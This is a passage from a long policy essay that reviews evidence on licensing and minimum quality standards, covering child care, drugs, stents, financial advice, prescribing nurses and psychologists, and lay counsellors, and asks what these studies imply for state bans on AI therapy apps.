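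The teacher study is one of the few with results by area. Larsen and colleagues checked whether districts with many poor or minority pupils lost good teachers when states tightened their rules. They found no clear sign of this, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule it out. Parents pay no fees at public schools, so the study cannot show what happens when a standard raises the price that poor people pay. In an earlier version, *Occupational Licensing and Quality* (2015), Larsen also used pupils' results and examined how effects varied with local income. The 2020 paper replaced it and measures only teachers' academic background.

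The midwifery laws probably helped disadvantaged families most. Black mothers used midwives much more than white mothers did, and maternal deaths fell mainly in states with large black populations. Deaths of nonwhite infants fell by 9.6 percent, compared with less than 3 percent for all infants, but Anderson and colleagues consider the infant results less certain than the maternal ones because many other campaigns against infant deaths were under way. They also estimated that maternal deaths fell by 5.4 percent for nonwhite mothers and 1.5 percent for white mothers, but these estimates used fewer years of data and neither was clearly different from zero.

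Standards therefore do not necessarily hurt the poor. The Illinois law removed Ash, but the midwifery laws mostly seem to have improved the service that disadvantaged families used.

### Who asks for licences

Economists use the term capture, usually associated with George Stigler's 1971 work, for regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. Kleiner and Soltas' results are consistent with capture, since people already in an occupation can gain from a rule that leaves consumers and later entrants worse off. Leland's finding that a profession is likely to set its own standard too high is also consistent with capture. Kleiner and Soltas cite research showing that more populous states license more occupations, which some economists take as a sign of capture. This is weak evidence, because a large state can also spread the cost of a licensing board over more people.

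The history of midwifery shows that a profession can want a rule for selfish reasons and still be right that it would help. Doctors competed with midwives for patients and led the campaign against them. They blamed midwives for puerperal fever, although doctors were more likely to spread it. Many midwives were black or foreign-born and lacked the political influence to respond. This looks like capture, but the licensing laws that followed reduced deaths.

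Marc Law and Sukkoo Kim (2005) studied doctors' own licences in the same era, scoring each state's rules on seven points, such as whether doctors had to pass an exam or complete four years of medical school, and comparing the scores with death rates. Anderson and colleagues report that states had fewer deaths from appendicitis and in childbirth when their rules were stricter. Law and Kim trusted the appendicitis result most because the illness strikes largely at random. If licensing had only limited competition, there would be no reason to expect fewer deaths. However, they had only three years of data on appendicitis (1910, 1920 and 1930) and two on maternal deaths, so some other change in the same states could explain the pattern.

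IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), the official announcement of the state's ban, lists protecting providers' jobs alongside protecting patients. Governments rarely state the aim of protecting jobs so openly. A legislator with that aim has a reason to prefer a ban to a safety test, because an app that passed the test would still compete with therapists.

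Supporters of such laws reply that licensing gives clients protections that software lacks. The Washington Examiner's *Illinois becomes first state to ban AI therapy* quotes the law's sponsor, Bob Morgan, objecting to "unqualified chatbots with no malpractice liability". A client can sue a careless therapist and ask the state to revoke the therapist's licence. This is a real difference, but a state could narrow it by making AI companies liable, without banning anything.

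New York state senator Kristen Gonzalez makes a narrower argument about fraud. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026), she says that chatbots have given users false medical licence numbers, and that it is already a crime for a person to pretend to have a licence. She says her bill, S7263, would still let people ask a chatbot for general advice, as long as the chatbot did not present itself as a licensed professional. This is much less restrictive than a reading that makes companies liable for any substantive professional advice. Her argument is hard to dismiss as regulatory capture, because even people who want cheap AI advice gain nothing from a false licence number.

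Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that licences keep the price of professional work high while AI cuts the cost of producing it. The difference is a rent, or income beyond what is needed to get the work done, and Lovén expects such rents to be politically unstable. If a lawyer can draft a $500 contract with $5 of computing and a few minutes of checking, clients will ask why they need the lawyer, and lawyers, with more income to protect, will have more reason to insist on the licence. The article is an opinion piece and offers no measurements. Competition among licensed lawyers could also bring the price down without any change in the law. Lovén proposes licences that make holders strictly liable for the AI work they sign, which would give clients something in return for the higher price.

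### Why voters support quality rules

Minimum standards are popular with people outside the profession, which capture does not explain. On the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson cites a poll in which 95 percent of respondents wanted doctors to have a licence. He doubts that politicians would support quality rules just to please producers if voters hated the rules.

Hanson doubts that ignorance about quality is the main reason either, because a rating would help uninformed buyers more than a ban. Yet governments ban products far more often than they publish ratings, and they make no exception for customers who can show that they understand the risk. Hanson imagines a shop that sells only products the government would otherwise ban. Customers would have to pass a test to show that they knew this, and book two days ahead to prevent impulse purchases. He thinks voters would be quite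 unlikely to allow such a shop.

Hanson himself explains support for quality rules by status. The rules mostly forbid things that poorer people would buy, so adopting them officially endorses richer people's choices as better. People in the middle support the rules because agreeing with the elite makes them look like potential members of it. Those who lose a product they used may keep quiet because complaining would reveal that they bought it. On this view, people who can afford a therapist might support a ban on therapy apps partly because it confirms that sensible people choose human therapy. Hanson infers that we would be better off without minimum standards, though he allows that poorer people would sometimes benefit from copying what richer people buy.

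One objection is that voters may be worried about other people. A parent could oppose Hanson's shop because a depressed son or daughter might pass the test, wait two days, and still come to harm. Ratings also take time and a clear head to use, and a person in crisis may have neither. Either concern would produce the popular support Hanson describes, even if voters cared nothing about status. His theory is also hard to refute, because he interprets support for a rule as a display of status and silence from those who lose by it as embarrassment.

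Researchers could test whether support for banning therapy apps is largely a display by asking some people for their views anonymously and others in front of their neighbours. If it is, support should be clearly lower in the anonymous group. They could also ask whether respondents would want the app for themselves if they could not afford a therapist. Neither explanation easily accounts for people who would use the app but still want to ban it for everyone else, unless they think they judge the risk better than others do.

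## Studies of standards for child care, medical devices and financial advice

Unlike occupational licensing, which restricts people, many minimum standards apply to firms or products, as rules for AI services do. American states, for example, limit how many infants each worker in a child care centre may look after. A centre that has to hire more staff can raise its fees, earn less or close, and parents who cannot pay the higher fees have to make other arrangements.

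### Child care centres in richer and poorer areas

*The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care* (Hotz and Xiao, 2005 working paper; journal version 2011) uses about 150,000 observations of individual child care centres from US Census Bureau records for 1987, 1992 and 1997. Hotz and Xiao treated each zip code as a market, because few parents travel far for child care. They measured quality by accreditation from a national association of educators, which inspects centres that apply and requires far more than any state's law does. Only 9.4 percent of centres were accredited in 1997.

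Hotz and Xiao studied two kinds of input standard: limits on the number of children per worker, and minimum schooling for directors and teachers. States with strict rules may also have parents who want better care, so they used difference-in-differences to compare states that changed their rules with states that did not. Nine states changed their limit for infants, and 15 changed the schooling they required of directors. The estimates would still be wrong if states tended to change their rules when local demand for child care was shifting.

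States allowed an average of about 4.4 infants per child care worker. Lowering the limit by one infant cut the number of centres by 9 to 11 percent, and requiring another year of schooling for directors cut it by 3 to 4 percent. The centres that stayed open did not take on more staff, so they probably did not replace the lost places.

An average limit on infants per worker had no clear effect on the number of centres compared with having no limit. Taken literally, the estimates imply that a limit looser than about 4.7 infants per worker is associated with more centres than no limit, and a stricter limit is associated with fewer. That would fit Leland's theory that a low standard can help a market and a high one can shrink it, but the comparison relies on only five states that had no limit in 1987.

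The effect depended heavily on local income. The figures below apply Hotz and Xiao's estimates to a rule that allows one fewer infant per worker. Zip codes with any centres had three or four on average.

| Median household income in the area (1997 dollars) | Change in number of centres |
|---|---|
| $20,000 | −0.41 |
| $30,000 | −0.23 |
| $40,000 | −0.04 |
| $50,000 | +0.14 |

A possible explanation is that richer parents want more centre care once a rule assures them of its quality, while poorer parents respond mainly to the higher price. Hotz and Xiao illustrate the contrast using areas with more extreme incomes, but their poor area has a median household income below $6,000, and hardly any real place is that poor.

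Quality rose in the centres that remained. Allowing one fewer infant per worker raised the share of accredited centres by about four percentage points. If a tenth of all centres closed and none of those had been accredited, the closures alone would raise the share by only one point. Some centres that already exceeded the legal minimum therefore seem to have improved further, as Ronnen's model of competing firms predicts.

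Hotz and Xiao conclude that richer areas got most of the improvement in quality, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence on closures. Tightening an existing infant limit raised accreditation about as much in poor areas as in rich ones. The gap between rich and poor areas appears only when they compare having a rule with having none, and most of those differences could be due to chance.

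### Where the children went

Many American children go to family day care homes, where one person typically looks after about three children under lighter rules than centres face. When states tightened the infant limit for centres, the number of these homes did not change, but revenue per home rose by about $1,800 a year. If fees stayed at the usual level of about $3,000 per child, that equals more than one extra child for every two homes. Revenue rose more in richer states, and the estimates imply that it fell in very poor ones. Poor children who lost a place may have been looked after by relatives, babysitters or a parent at home, but Hotz and Xiao had no data on these kinds of care.

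In *Accidents Will Happen?*, Currie and Hotz (2001) studied how child care regulation affects children's safety. In their model, requiring better-qualified staff raises the price of regulated care. It also makes that care safer and assures parents of this, so some are willing to pay more. Parents who value the extra safety at less than the price increase, often because they have little money, switch to unregulated care. The children who stay in regulated care become safer, but those who leave are likely to be at greater risk.

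A few departures can cancel the gain. Currie and Hotz cite a study that found 14.3 injuries needing medical attention per 100 children a year in day care centres, against 35 in the community at large. Suppose that a rule cuts injuries in centres by 18 percent, and that children who leave face the community rate. Every 100 children who stay avoid 2.6 injuries, and every 100 who leave suffer 20.7 more. Total injuries rise if more than about 11 percent leave. (The two rates may cover different ages and hours, so the real gap could be smaller.)

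In a survey that followed 6,828 young children, Currie and Hotz found that accidents needing medical attention fell by 72 percent when states required head caregivers to have at least a high school education. That estimate is implausibly large, because most of the children were not in day care centres. But the effect was concentrated among children of working mothers, where a real effect should appear.

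The draft compares deaths among children under five with deaths among children aged five to nine, who spend less time in child care. It estimates that the rule could prevent 18 percent of accidental deaths in child care, assuming that a fifth of young children's accidental deaths, excluding those of car passengers, happen there. The draft's baseline of 215 deaths per 100,000 children is ten times what its table of death rates implies. If the estimated reduction is also ten times too high, the 18 percent figure would not change, but saving a life would cost ten times the $3.9 million that the draft reports.

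Deaths of young pedestrians rose under the same rule. Currie and Hotz interpret this as a sign that some children had moved to informal care, where an adult might take them along on errands. The published version, *Accidents will happen?* (2004), reaches the same general conclusion that requiring more education of centre directors reduces injuries but pushes some children out of regulated care. It finds that frequent inspections and stricter limits on children per worker also push children out.

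The versions differ on which children lose. NBER's *Child Care Regulations Yield Mixed Results*, a summary of an earlier draft, reports that black children were more likely to leave regulated care. In the 2001 draft, inspection rules kept black children out of child care, but education rules mainly pushed out white children and children of better-educated mothers. *Regulating Child Care* (Hotz and Kilbourn, 1994) suggested that regulation deters families whose children might gain most from organised care. Which groups lose therefore seems to depend on the rule. Insurance rules, which sound more relevant to safety than education rules, reduced the use of centres in every group without clearly preventing injuries.

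### New drugs after 1962

From 1938, American drug makers had to show that a new drug was safe. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects in Europe, Congress also required them to prove that a new drug worked, and gave the FDA control over how they tested it. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of drugs with a new active chemical fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70.

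Peltzman estimated how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, using an equation that related earlier introductions to the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. It predicted about 41 a year, so he attributed the whole decline to the law. The equation was based on only 15 years of data, but British figures give his conclusion some independent support. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, so a worldwide shortage of new ideas is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

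Consumers would benefit from having fewer drugs if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had fooled doctors into prescribing useless drugs, sales would have dropped once the doctors learned better. Sales had barely changed four years after a drug's launch, so he concluded that there had been little waste to prevent. Seidman reports the resulting estimates in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*. Consumers saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but lost $300–400 million from having fewer drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million from weaker competition. Peltzman compared the net loss to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases.

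Seidman explains why drug sales are poor evidence of a drug's value. The doctor chooses the drug but neither takes it nor pays for it, and can learn little about it from experience without a large controlled experiment. If so, doctors could have kept prescribing a useless drug for four years or more. Peltzman partly anticipated this objection by using expert ratings of drugs in place of sales, and still found a net loss. The article did not cover drug safety, which Peltzman dealt with separately by weighing an occasional disaster like thalidomide against delays to major new treatments. Seidman considers this comparison highly speculative.

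More recent work also finds that delay and barriers to entry can be expensive. *Peltzman Revisited* reports that after the United States made it easier to sell generic drugs in 2017, more manufacturers entered the market and prescription prices fell. It also reports that consumers gained more from the change than they lost through weaker innovation. But generics are copies of drugs that have already been tested, so this is poor evidence that new products should be tested less.

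### How much testing is worth the wait

Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, estimated how long regulators should make patients wait for better evidence. They used data from 2004 to 2013 on coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. Europe and the United States both required evidence of safety, but the United States usually also required a large trial of effectiveness. On average, European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. Published trials completed before a stent went on sale had a median of 1,313 patients for the United States and 280 for Europe.

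These differences let Grennan and Town study the value of the extra trials to European doctors, who could already buy stents that were still in American trials. Use of those stents became steadier over time and rose on average. Use of stents that were not in American trials did neither, although doctors had been just as uncertain about them at first. Doctors apparently learned something from the trials that they did not learn from everyday use.

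Grennan and Town then built a model in which longer trials make doctors more certain of stents' quality, but delay their sale and discourage some firms from selling them at all. The best policy they found was to require trials 16 or 17 months longer than Europe did, which was statistically indistinguishable from American practice. The table shows their results for total gains, including firms' profits. In cells with two numbers, the first is for the case where the cost of trials keeps many products off the market, and the second is for the case where it keeps fewer off.

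| Assumption | Best length of extra testing | Gain over Europe's rules |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated for stents | 16–17 months | 4–6% |
| Quality half as uncertain | 0–1 month | about 0% |
| Quality twice as uncertain | 18–19 months | 10–13% |
| Trials five times as expensive | 0–17 months | 0–6% |
| No stents on the market yet | 7–8 months | 4–5% |

The last row applies to people who cannot reach a therapist. Patients with no existing product to fall back on lose more by waiting, so the best trial is about half as long. But AI therapy also resembles the third row, because the quality of its products is very uncertain, and this favors a longer trial. Since these effects oppose each other, the figure for stents is a poor guide to how long a trial of an app should last.

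Grennan and Town also found that if regulators could learn as much from products already in use as from a trial, at no cost, extra testing before sale would be unnecessary and the total gain could rise by as much as 18 percent. But doctors had learned practically nothing from everyday use of stents, partly because nobody systematically linked the stents used to patients' later health. AI companies store conversations automatically, but they would still need to find out how users fared.

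Using this method for AI services would require the same apps to be on sale under two different testing rules. State laws could create that difference if some required evidence instead of banning the service. Researchers would also need monthly data on who used the apps, the dates when trial results came out, and measures of users' health. Grennan and Town could treat heart specialists' choices as a guide to quality because these doctors follow the research closely, and Grennan and Town also checked their estimates against clinical results. The choices of AI users are a less reliable guide. Free chatbots also have no price to indicate how much users value them, so an experiment might have to measure how much people would pay to keep access, or how much they would accept to give it up.

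Because companies update their AI models often, regulators would also have to decide which changes require a new trial. Both regions in the study already had a basic safety rule, so the study could not measure the value of having one, which may be the most important question for therapy apps.

### Financial advice in Britain

Before 2013, many people in Britain who took financial advice paid no visible fee. The company whose product they bought paid the adviser a commission, which gave advisers a reason to recommend the products that paid the highest commission. The regulator's Retail Distribution Review banned commission on new investment advice from the start of 2013 and raised the minimum qualification for advisers from about the level of a school-leaving exam to that of the first year of a university degree.

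The number of advisers fell from about 40,000 at the end of 2011 to about 31,000 a year later, and then roughly levelled off. The consultancy Europe Economics reviewed the reform for the regulator in 2014 and found that product charges had fallen and that advisers were selling less of the products that had paid high commission. It found little evidence that advice had become much harder to get. The Treasury and the regulator were more worried about access in their 2016 Financial Advice Market Review. Between 2013 and 2015, the share of advice firms that asked new clients for more than £100,000 in investments rose from about 13 to 32 percent.

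In the British debate, the "advice gap" refers to people who want financial advice but cannot get it at a price they are willing to pay. Suppose proper advice costs £900 to give. That is less than half a percent of £200,000 in savings, but 18 percent of £5,000. A 3 percent commission would bring in £6,000 from the larger saver and £150 from the smaller one, so firms could use large sales to cover losses on small ones. If firms charged fees instead, the smaller saver would see the full cost and probably go without advice.

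The gap may have causes other than the reform. Some banks had already stopped advising ordinary customers after fines for bad advice. Barclays, for example, closed its financial planning business in early 2011, within weeks of a £7.7 million fine. Firms also feared that clients would claim compensation years later, a risk that makes small accounts less attractive whatever the rules on commission. Some clients may have decided that advice was not worth its price once they could see it. They are not necessarily worse off, since they had previously paid for it through higher product charges. The reform applied to the whole country at once, so researchers cannot separate these explanations by comparing affected and unaffected regions.

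The regulator, now the Financial Conduct Authority, later created a lighter service called targeted support, which firms have been able to offer since April 2026. A firm may suggest a course of action designed for a group of people in similar circumstances, such as those withdrawing money from their pensions too fast, without fully reviewing each person's finances. The authority forecasts that at least 18 million people will benefit over ten years. Only about 9 percent of adults had taken full advice in the year to May 2024. Full advice must still meet the high standard, but not every personal suggestion has to. A similar rule for AI could let a chatbot suggest exercises for mild anxiety while reserving diagnosis for licensed professionals.

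### A duty to the client

Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi studied a different kind of standard in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (2019). A fiduciary duty obliges an adviser to act in the client's interest. American courts impose it on brokers in only some states, so the economists compared sales of annuities, a type of retirement investment, in neighbouring counties on either side of state borders.

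Clients of brokers who owed the duty bought annuities with risk-adjusted returns about a quarter of a percentage point higher per year, or about $250 a year on $100,000. The evidence suggested that the duty had this effect by stopping brokers from giving bad advice rather than by raising costs until worse brokers left, and the economists argued that a somewhat stricter duty would improve advice further. This result is more encouraging than the loss of child care centres in poor areas. However, the data came from one financial company's sales, so they are better evidence about people who bought an annuity than about people who went without advice.

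The duty directly addresses the conflict of interest that made the advice bad. It does not require more schooling or more staff per client, which may be why it improved advice without driving firms away. The British reform also addressed the conflict, by banning commission, but it required higher qualifications at the same time, so it is hard to tell which part caused which effect.

### What carries over to AI advice

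For users, child care is the closest parallel to AI advice. Strict rules for child care centres left parents the option of lightly regulated day care homes, just as bans on therapy apps leave users the option of general-purpose chatbots. But a day care home can take only a few more children, while a chatbot has no such limit on new users.

Extra child care workers raise the cost of each place, so fees rise even at large centres, whereas the cost of an app's trial is the same however many people use the app. The loss of child care centres in poor areas is therefore a weak guide to how a testing rule would affect the price of a popular app, but a better guide to the effects of requiring a human to supervise every conversation. For small AI firms, drug approval is the better comparison because it also has a large fixed cost.

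The people judging quality also have different evidence. Heart specialists read trial results, and parents see their child every evening. A user of a therapy app has neither advantage. This strengthens the case for some standard but makes its effects harder to measure, because sales and satisfaction could both rise under a rule that did nothing for users' health.

All these rules let firms stay in business if they met a condition. A child care centre could hire another worker, a stent maker could run a trial, and a British adviser could sit an exam. These studies are therefore better evidence about the tests Illinois might have set for Ash than about the ban it chose.

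## Studies of letting less-qualified people treat mental illness

What patients gain when a government loosens a standard is a guide to what they lose when it imposes one. In mental health care, many American states have let nurses prescribe drugs without a doctor's oversight, and a few have let psychologists prescribe. Researchers in Zimbabwe and India have gone further and trained people with no mental health qualifications to give therapy.

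### Nurses who prescribe without a doctor

Nurse practitioners are registered nurses with advanced degrees. Many states let them prescribe only under an agreement with a doctor. These doctors can be hard to find or afford, and some nurse practitioners have reportedly had to stop practising when theirs retired or died. Between 1990 and 2014, 18 states dropped the requirement. *Just What the Nurse Practitioner Ordered* (Alexander and Schnell, 2017 working paper, published in a journal in 2019) used a difference-in-differences comparison to measure the effect on mental health.

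Alexander and Schnell's first measure came from a telephone survey with 6.5 million responses, which asked on how many of the past 30 days a person's mental health had been "not good". The average was 3.4 days, and it fell by 0.17 days, or 5 percent, when nurse practitioners gained independence. The drop was 0.12 days in states with more psychiatrists and 0.29 in states where they were scarcer. In the latter states, it was 0.41 days among people with no education beyond high school. This pattern would be expected if a new provider matters most to people whose alternatives are poor. But the overall result disappears when the analysis allows each state its own long-run trend. Alexander and Schnell reply that too little variation then remains to detect an effect. They may be right, but the original result could also have arisen because mental health was already improving in some states.

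Alexander and Schnell's second measure was deaths from suicide and from accidental poisoning, drowning and similar causes, because coroners often cannot tell a suicide from an accident. They found no clear change in all counties combined. But in counties with fewer than one psychiatrist per 30,000 people, they estimate that these deaths fell by 5.8 per quarter, or 11 percent.

That figure cannot be right as a number of deaths. The 11 percent is relative to an average of 51 deaths a quarter. That average mostly reflects large counties, but counties short of psychiatrists tend to be small. The paper's figures for population and death rates imply only about five such deaths a quarter in a typical county that was short of psychiatrists and changed its rules, so the estimated fall is larger than the total. A likely reason is that the main analysis uses numbers of deaths instead of rates, and numbers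 rise by less in small counties when deaths are rising nationally. Alexander and Schnell report that the effect is in the same direction but smaller and less certain when they use rates. For suicides alone, the estimated fall in these counties could easily be due to chance.

Prescription records from 2006 to 2014 show more directly who gained access. Antidepressant prescriptions per person eligible for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, rose by more than half after the change, but there was no clear rise in the population as a whole. Opioid prescriptions also seem to have risen, by about 4 percent, and such an increase is a risk of giving anyone a general power to prescribe.

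Nurse practitioners already treated patients before these laws and kept their own licences afterwards. Eight of the 24 states that allowed independent prescribing by 2014 still required a period of supervision first. The study therefore measures the effect of removing one safeguard on trained professionals while several others remain.

### Psychologists who prescribe

New Mexico in 2002 and Louisiana in 2004 let psychologists prescribe psychiatric drugs after extra training. New Mexico required 450 hours of teaching and 400 hours of supervised practice. *Deaths of Despair* (Roy Choudhury and Plemmons, 2021) used death records from 1999 to 2018 and found that suicides there fell by 5 to 7 percent relative to other states. The journal version, *Effects of giving psychologists prescriptive authority* (Plemmons and Roy, 2023), gives the same range.

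The working paper also found that suicides fell by 7 to 8 percent among men and rose by 8 percent among women. The rise among women is weak evidence of harm because it appears only after adjusting for the characteristics of the people who died, and the law could have changed those characteristics.

An effect of 5 percent is hard to believe because so few psychologists took up the power to prescribe. Robiner and Tompkins, who are critics of the policy, counted 73 in New Mexico and 116 in Louisiana, about 1 percent of all prescribers there (*The Workforce of Prescribing Psychologists*, 2024). If each of the 73 treated 200 patients, they would reach 14,600 people, or 0.7 percent of New Mexico's population. For the state's suicides to fall by 5 percent, those patients would need to have seven times the average risk of suicide, and treatment would have to prevent every death. If treatment prevented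 a third of the deaths, they would need about 22 times the average risk. There were also fewer prescribing psychologists for most of the period studied. Roy Choudhury and Plemmons count New Mexico's law as in effect from 2003, but no psychologist wrote a prescription there until 2005.

Hughes, McGrath and Thomas (2022), in *Evaluating the impact of prescriptive authority for psychologists*, tried to replicate the finding. They compared Louisiana and New Mexico each with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before 2005. Suicides did not change immediately in either state. Louisiana's suicide rate then rose by 0.16 per 100,000 people a year, compared with 0.28 in its comparison group, but New Mexico's rose no more slowly than its comparison group's. Hurricane Katrina struck Louisiana in the year prescribing began, which makes any comparison there doubtful.

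Hughes and his co-authors found that deaths doctors attributed to mental illness fell immediately in New Mexico. But their category includes dementia, which probably accounts for most of these deaths and which psychiatric drugs do not cure. McGrath has also directed a programme that trains psychologists to prescribe.

The Archbridge Institute's *Reduce Suicide Rates by Expanding Psychologists’ Prescriptive Authority* summarises a 2026 study that Roy Choudhury wrote with Shishir Shakya. Suicide rates were lower in counties with better access to mental health care, and the link was strongest when the measure of access included psychiatrists. The data cover only 2016 to 2019, so they cannot show what changed in New Mexico or Louisiana when those states passed their laws.

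Evidence on safety is somewhat better. *Assessing the safety and efficacy of prescribing psychologists* (Hughes, Niznik and colleagues, 2025) examined the insurance claims of 307,478 patients. Patients of prescribing psychologists had a 24 percent lower rate of visits for adverse drug effects than patients of psychiatrists and a similar rate of psychiatric emergencies, but more than double the emergency rate of patients who saw primary care doctors. Sicker people tend to see specialists, so differences between the patients may partly explain both comparisons, despite the study's adjustments. Everyone in the study had private insurance, so it offers little information about people who would otherwise have had no care.

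Doctors' organisations still oppose the reform. In *Put focus on real fixes for America’s mental health care shortage*, the American Medical Association argues that psychologists lack the training to prescribe, and notes that bills to let them do so failed in nine states in 2025. Its members would face more competition if such bills passed, but the evidence that the reform saves lives is too weak to prove the association wrong.

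Few psychologists chose to spend the time and money on the extra training needed to prescribe, whereas a single approved app could serve a whole state. The limited reach of prescribing psychologists is therefore a poor guide to how much good or harm an AI rule would do.

### Lay counsellors in Zimbabwe and India

Task-shifting means moving work from specialists to people with less training. *Effect of a primary care-based psychological intervention on symptoms* (Chibanda, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of the Friendship Bench in Zimbabwe, which then had ten psychiatrists for 13 million people. Lay health workers met patients on a bench outside a clinic in Harare. The workers were all women, on average 53 years old with ten years of schooling. Each patient chose a problem, such as unemployment, and worked out a plan to deal with it.

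Patel, Weobong and colleagues (2017), in *The Healthy Activity Program (HAP), a lay counsellor-delivered brief psychological treatment*, tested a different therapy in Goa, India, based on behavioural activation, which helps depressed people plan and resume worthwhile activities. Eleven lay counsellors treated people with moderately severe or severe depression, mostly in the patients' homes. Both trials assigned treatment at random, by clinic in Zimbabwe and by patient in India.

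| | Friendship Bench | Healthy Activity Program |
|---|---|---|
| People in the trial | 573, at 24 clinics | 495, at 10 health centres |
| Sessions | Six, plus an optional peer group | Six to eight |
| Comparison group | Nurse's assessment, brief counselling, option of medication | Doctor's usual care, with screening results and treatment guidelines |
| Main results | Symptom score of 3.8 against 8.9 (out of 14) after six months | Remission in 64% against 39% after three months |
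| Training | Nine days | Three weeks, then a six-month internship |
| Supervision | Senior health workers; staff checked recordings of sessions | Weekly group review of recordings; individual supervision twice a month |
| Harder cases | Referral to a supervisor or psychiatrist | Referral to specialists |

The benefits were large. In Zimbabwe, 14 percent of the treated group had symptoms of depression at the end, compared with 50 percent of the control group. The Indian programme reduced the severity of depression by 0.48 standard deviations, a moderate effect. It helped the most severely depressed patients most. About one in five of its patients reported suicidal thoughts or attempts in the previous three months, compared with about one in three in the control group.

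The Friendship Bench result may not be due to the therapy alone. The peer group taught members to crochet bags they could sell, and two-thirds of the patients had reported a loss of income. The trial also included few men and followed patients for only six months, according to King's College London, where one of the researchers worked.

Later results are mostly encouraging, with exceptions. Rahman and Chiumento (2016), in *Effect of a Multicomponent Behavioral Intervention*, found that lay health workers also reduced anxiety and depression in a conflict-affected area. Weobong, Weiss and colleagues (2017), in *Sustained effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of the Healthy Activity Programme*, found that the Indian programme still had benefits after a year. *A guide to selecting psychological interventions* (2025) lists a lasting effect on depression in that trial but none on disability or suicidal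 behaviour. It also lists a success for the same programme in Nepal and a 2023 trial in which the Friendship Bench improved neither depression nor general symptoms among people with HIV, although 88 percent of patients attended every session.

The two best-known trials probably overstate the typical effect. In 2022, Eirini Karyotaki and colleagues combined records of about 4,100 people from 11 trials of task-shifting in poorer countries and found an average improvement in depression of 0.32 standard deviations.

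Most people in the usual-care comparison groups had no therapist, so those comparisons cannot show whether lay counsellors are as good as therapists. Daisy Singla and colleagues tested this in a trial in Canada and the United States, published in 2025. They randomly assigned 1,230 pregnant women and new mothers with symptoms of depression to either a mental health specialist or a trained nurse, midwife or doula (a birth companion). With short training and supervision, the non-specialists did about as well as the specialists, so a mental health licence added little for this therapy and these patients.

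None of these trials was large enough to measure rare harm. In the Indian trial, the treated group had four suicide attempts and two deaths, and the comparison group had three attempts and no deaths. Such small differences could be due to chance. If the treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 78 percent chance that it seriously harmed none of the 245 people who received it.

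### From lay counsellors to chatbots

The trials support part of the case against a ban like the one in Illinois. They show that a provider without the usual credential can help people who would otherwise get little help, so a law requiring the credential can deprive those people of good care. They do not show that an unsupervised provider is safe, because the counsellors had passed tests of skill or completed set training, worked from a manual, and had someone to call when a patient got worse. The researchers also chose the patients. The Friendship Bench trial excluded people who intended to kill themselves or had psychosis or dementia, and sent them to a hospital. It did admit people with suicidal thoughts but no intent, and *Lay-delivered talk therapies for adults affected by humanitarian crises*, a 2021 review, reports that they benefited about as much as the other patients.

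An AI service could copy some of these safeguards more easily than others.

| Safeguard in the trials | Could an AI service have it? |
|---|---|
| Test of skill before treating patients | Yes, but the company would have to repeat it when the model changes |
| Manual for each session | Partly: a developer can supply one but cannot guarantee that the model follows it |
| Recording and rating of sessions | Yes, with users' consent |
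| Exclusion of people in immediate danger | Partly: an app can ask, but users may not answer honestly |
| Repeated symptom checks | Yes |
| Referral to a specialist | Only where a specialist is available and someone pays |
| Home visit after missed sessions | Only if the company employs people to make them |
| A counsellor who answers personally for her work | No, though the company could answer for it |

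Software has its clearest advantage in rating sessions. All users of an app talk to the same model, so experts who rated a few thousand conversations could measure its usual quality well. To find dangerous replies that occur once in 100,000 conversations, a company would need an automatic search, which would miss some of them. Human supervisors worked with far fewer conversations. According to *Scaling up the task-sharing of psychological therapies*, the counsellors now expanding the Indian programme each see only two to four patients at a time.

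Referral is harder to provide to the people who most need an app. A chatbot can tell the woman in Chicago to see a psychiatrist, but she cannot afford even a therapist. In Harare the psychiatrist was part of the programme. To offer the same protection, an app would have to include a clinician's time in its price, unless a public health service provided that time. Little of it might be needed, since the Indian counsellors referred just seven patients to specialists.

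A purpose-built service such as Ash could adopt most of the list if a state required it. This would be harder for a general-purpose chatbot, because it would have to identify which users were seeking treatment before it could screen them or track their symptoms. For example, someone who starts by asking for help with a cover letter may mention an hour later that she can't see the point of going on.

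On a strict reading, the Illinois law could also stop a lay health worker from offering the Friendship Bench's problem-solving therapy in Chicago, unless she qualified for the peer-support exemption.

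## Controlled trials of AI advice

A ban on therapy apps hurts users only if the apps would have helped them. Randomized trials can measure whether an app helps, but the result depends on what the comparison group gets. The woman in Chicago has no therapist, so the relevant trials for her compare an app with no treatment or with the ChatGPT conversations she has now. Someone who already sees a therapist needs to know whether an app works as well as the therapist does. An app that worked better than no treatment but much less well than a therapist would be far more useful to her than to someone who already has a therapist.

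Researchers usually put the comparison group on a waiting list to represent no treatment. This may exaggerate the benefit, because people who expect help in two months have less reason to look for it elsewhere. Studies with no comparison group, like Slingshot's study of Ash, exaggerate it more. People tend to download an app like Ash when they feel especially bad, and many would have felt better a few weeks later anyway.

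### Apps compared with no treatment

Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, report the Dartmouth trial of the chatbot Therabot. The researchers gave it to 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and put 104 others on a waiting list. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, after eight weeks symptoms had fallen by 51 percent among users with depression and 31 percent among those with anxiety.

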